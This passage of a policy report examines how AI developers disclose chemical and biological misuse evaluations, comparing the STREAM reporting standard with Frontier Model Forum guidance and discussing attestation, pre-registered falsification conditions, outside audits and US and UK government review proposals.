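Three reports are too few to describe an industry, and Reed and colleagues say their findings may not represent even the three companies' later practice. They also chose relatively detailed reports. Some other companies had published no report for their leading model, or too little about ChemBio tests to grade. The results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much the industry disclosed in spring 2025.

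The grades may also understate what readers could learn because they leave out human uplift studies and red teaming, which STREAM's first version does not cover. For example, Anthropic's trial of uplift in acquiring bioweapons earned no credit as a test in its own right, however well it was reported. A company that put its effort into such studies could look less open in this comparison than it was.

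All three graders helped write STREAM, and Righetti also wrote the checklist it grew from. They therefore knew the criteria well, but they also had an interest in showing that the standard finds real problems. They reduced the risk of unfair grades by publishing their reasons and inviting the companies to respond, but neither step shows whether someone who had no part in writing STREAM would reach the same conclusions.

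McCaslin and colleagues wanted different readers to grade a report in much the same way. They found that some subjective judgment was unavoidable, and they expect reasonable people to disagree with some of their grades. They say that only a few disagreements went to a vote, but the text of the paper gives no figure for how often the two analysts agreed before they met. Under STREAM, developers should report this kind of figure when people grade a model's answers.

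The broad findings do not depend on borderline grades. Graders can easily check whether a report includes a sample question, and usually whether it includes human scores. Deciding whether it describes elicitation in enough detail takes more judgment, so the exact counts are less certain than the examples.

### Reporting since spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and his co-authors had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. They recommended that others repeat the grading on newer models. Broader gradings offer some indirect evidence of what has happened since.

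The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. One of its reviewers complained that companies usually did not explain how a given test related to the risk, or state the limits of that connection. The report came out a month before STREAM, so the reviewer reached a similar criticism without using the standard. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave all three companies a C+ for risk assessment and none of the other six more than a D+. This fits the authors' warning that the three reports they graded came from the more open end of the industry.

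The higher grades for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are weak evidence of better reporting. The index grades risk assessment on six indicators rather than STREAM's criteria, so a company could raise its grade without adding any of the missing details to its benchmark results.

At Anthropic, at least, the tests now have to answer a different question. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company's assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore focused on whether the model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. The newest automated test for this that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in its May 2026 report on Claude Opus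 4.8.

For models like these, readers need to know how the model compares with specialists, rather than with science undergraduates, and which results would have led Anthropic to conclude that it could substitute for specialists. STREAM's first version can accommodate some of this. It already asks developers to describe the expected output of long tasks, and gives a complete genetic sequence as an example. Human baselines will be harder to provide, because few people have the relevant expertise and their time is expensive. The standard lets developers use a panel of experts to set thresholds instead, but readers would then depend on the panel's judgment of a kind of help that nobody has yet measured directly.

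## How outsiders can check what is not published

A company that tests a model for ChemBio misuse has good reasons to keep some details private. McCaslin and colleagues list several information hazards, which are true details that could help someone cause harm. These hazards include detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Elicitation methods and unpublished test questions can also be sensitive.

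If a company says its model failed a private test but cannot describe the questions or the elicitation, readers have to take its word. The two papers Reed co-wrote offer three partial remedies: companies can redact the sensitive parts of a sample question, show the full details to an independent party that vouches for them, and publish in advance which results would signal a higher risk.

### Redacting a sample question

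A sample question with its sensitive parts blacked out must still show readers how complex the task is. The STREAM paper includes an invented example that asks for a laboratory protocol to alter a pathogen. In it, the developer has removed the pathogen's name, the trait to be altered and the substance of the answer. Readers can still see that a good answer needs step-by-step procedures and a way to confirm that they worked, and that the missing steps take up about 600 words. The developer also says that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and that the level of detail is typical.

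This is enough to show that the test demands a long technical plan, which is much of what readers could not learn from Anthropic's report on its private 33-question test. Readers still cannot judge whether the answer is correct, and they have to rely on the developer's word that the question is typical. An outside party could reduce that reliance by picking the sample at random.

### Attestation

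STREAM calls an independent party's public statement about unpublished details an "attestation". A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to the independent party, says so in its report and includes the attestation.

The developer decides what to withhold. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria most likely to cause problems, but they let a developer use attestation for any other detail if the developer reasonably believes publishing it would not be in the public interest. They could hardly have listed every hazard in advance, but a developer could use this freedom to hide something merely embarrassing. It would help if the attesting party also said whether the secrecy was justified.

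The authors suggest government AI safety or security institutes as possible attesters. These institutes can handle sensitive material and have staff who run similar tests, but they may depend on the companies' goodwill. In August 2026, UK testing of models before release was still voluntary, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), so an institute that criticised a company harshly might worry about losing access to its next model.

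The developer must confirm that it shared the specific information missing from the report, so a general remark that an institute "reviewed our testing" would not be enough. It is less clear what the institute must do with the information, because the requirement varies. A developer can omit methods for defeating its safeguards if it has shared them with at least one third party. If only sensitive details could show that its elicitation was thorough, it should provide an attestation that the work was rigorous. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues also suggest that the third party verify that the developer followed best practices and say so publicly.

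A receipt proves only that someone else has the file. In a useful attestation, the outside party would state what it examined, how long it had, whether it ran any tests itself, and whether it could find a way to raise the model's score. The grading rule in the October 2025 paper does not distinguish weak attestations from strong ones.

A review by outside experts is better evidence when the experts state their conclusions in their own words. In one of the STREAM paper's invented examples, a developer has assessed 12 threat scenarios that it considers too dangerous to describe. It reports that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. Because the developer summarized the experts' conclusions, readers cannot see whether the experts attached conditions.

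McCaslin and colleagues describe attestation without saying who should pay for it. This is a gap because an evaluator paid by a company has a reason to keep that company happy. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and face a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The STREAM paper's sample text about human graders discloses that the developer paid them and that they had no continuing conflicts of interest. A developer could add the same sentence about an attester.

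For full credit, STREAM requires developers to explain how they handled any notable disagreement over the results. In the paper's example, three outside experts vote two to one in favor of the developer's risk rating but call the minority's concerns technically sound. The developer then shares all the positions with the UK and US government institutes and adopts a compromise very close to what they recommend.

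In the example, the institute provided a statement. If it had objected and declined to provide one, the report might have lacked an attestation, and readers would not have known whether the institute refused or the developer never asked. To prevent this, the developer and the institute could agree before the review that the institute may publish its conclusion, whatever it is.

An attester may also be unable to check the final version of a product. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers who see an institute's name in a report may assume that it approved the product they are using, so an attestation should specify which model and safeguards the attester examined.

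### Publishing a falsification condition in advance

A falsification condition is more useful if the developer registers it before running the tests, either publicly or with a credible third party, because this makes it harder to change the condition after seeing the scores. A developer that later changes its interpretation should say so.

The imaginary developer in the STREAM paper registers its condition privately with the UK and US institutes. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing an indicative set of results instead. If the registration is private, readers have to rely on the developer's account of what it registered and when, unless one of the institutes confirms it.

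Publishing the conditions before the tests would also let biosecurity experts object to any that were too easy to satisfy. For example, a company could promise to raise its risk rating only after results it knew were very unlikely.

Even a public condition may depend on private evidence. Readers could check some of the imaginary developer's five findings against published results, such as whether the model improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. But the list also includes a "major" increase in threat level in at least four scenarios from internal testing, which the developer cannot describe, and a majority vote by its own expert panel. Someone outside the company would have to confirm those two results before readers could rely on the public condition.

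### The Frontier Model Forum's case for more caution

The industry's own guidance is more restrictive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* has three tiers. The middle one is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. The private tier covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model, although a developer might share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

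| Information | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Publish one, with hazardous details redacted | Publish one, with hazardous details redacted |
| Threat model | Share the full version only within trusted networks | Publish the type of actor, the route to harm and the AI capabilities involved |
| Elicitation | Publish the effort spent or general principles; keep further detail within trusted networks or private | Publish the methods, with prompts and settings for full credit; use attestation for sensitive details |
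| Interpretation of results | Publish the general risk level; share detailed analysis within trusted networks | Publish the conclusion, which tests counted most and what would have changed it |
| Methods of human uplift studies | Keep in-depth methods within trusted networks or private | Publish as much about the task as is feasible and safe |

The Forum worries about "attention hazards" as well as information hazards. A report might contain no useful instructions and still alert someone to a way of misusing AI that they had not considered. For the most severe threats, the Forum would mostly withhold fully specified threat models even from trusted networks.

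Reed and his co-authors put more weight on the mistakes that secrecy can leave uncorrected. They acknowledge that several developers already share many details with government institutes and other selected organisations, but argue that a wider pool of reviewers could still find ways to improve the tests. A small trusted network may lack the specialist who would notice a bad question.

The two sides may be closer on threat models than the table suggests. STREAM's minimum is a short description, which a company could probably give without publishing a "fully specified" threat model. The two sides also agree on the sample question. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded contained one, and the industry's own guidance makes it hard to blame that omission on security.

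STREAM and the Forum differ more seriously on elicitation. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish their elicitation methods, but there was too little consensus to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests a company might publish the number of hours it spent or a general principle such as the use of tools. A report that disclosed only this would probably score zero on STREAM's elicitation criterion unless it also included an attestation.

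The Forum does not ask members of a trusted network to tell the public what they concluded. A network can therefore help companies and governments understand a risk while everyone else still has only the company's word. Attestation would give readers some independent evidence without moving any sensitive material into the public tier, so a company could use it and still follow the Forum's guidance on secrecy.

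Some experts told the Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the details are less likely to help an attacker. Outside review is also especially important in these cases, because the company is using the result to argue that the model is safe. The second reason seems stronger because it doesn't depend on the claim being true, which is what reviewers are trying to find out.

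The Forum adds that once a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is understandable, but the public could see less as models become more dangerous. Outsiders would then have to rely more on attesters and on tests the company does not run.

### Tests and audits by outsiders

An outside evaluator can choose its own questions, while an attester relies on the files the company chose to hand over. The UK AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that independent evaluations often have more legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for.

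Outsiders can add information by running harder tests than the developer did. For example, SecureBio retested OpenAI's o3 and o1 and found an improvement that OpenAI's own, easier test had missed. A fuller description of OpenAI's test could not have revealed that improvement.

Outside evaluators face the same scientific problems as companies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluation, said that each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several AI agents, adds sources of variation. Even an independent tester with no reason to flatter the company may produce a score that predicts little about real misuse.

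Some outside evaluations cover a company's safety procedures instead of a particular model. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR reports that the pledge is voluntary. An auditor with access to internal records could find out things that a benchmark cannot show, such as whether staff set a threshold before they saw the score, or whether a report left out an inconvenient test.

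*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that AI companies set up internal courts to interpret the written principles that guide their models' behaviour. Users could flag contested responses, and a panel of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would rule on the most important cases. The court would invite outside comments and publish its reasons, and the company would use the rulings to train its models.

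The article is about how models should behave and does not discuss how to verify safety tests. It shares the earlier papers' interest in making companies explain their decisions in public, but takes the opposite view on independence. Darmon and Reed want the court inside the company, at least at first, because its members would need technical knowledge and its rulings would change the model itself. They think Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about social media posts, suffered from being outside the company and making recommendations that Meta could reject. That is a reasonable argument about a body whose decisions must be carried out. But an attester's job is to check a company's claims, and readers have little reason to believe one that works for that company.

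### Government reviews and legal requirements

A government can examine sensitive material without telling the public what it found. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework for testing advanced models. Developers would give the government access to the models for up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticises the lack of any requirement to disclose how the group assesses models, and writes that the White House intended to keep the framework secret.

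De Mooy accepts that some of the work must stay classified. She points out that the US government has for decades published the technical thresholds in its export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She suggests that officials do the same for AI by publishing the capability level that triggers a review and keeping the tests classified. Reed and his co-authors would similarly publish the results that signal danger and withhold hazardous test content.

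The US order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to go further, arguing that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November, he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would cover models' ability to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons and normally take 30 days, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

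That bill is still in committee. eWeek reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but declined to rule out legislation. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028.
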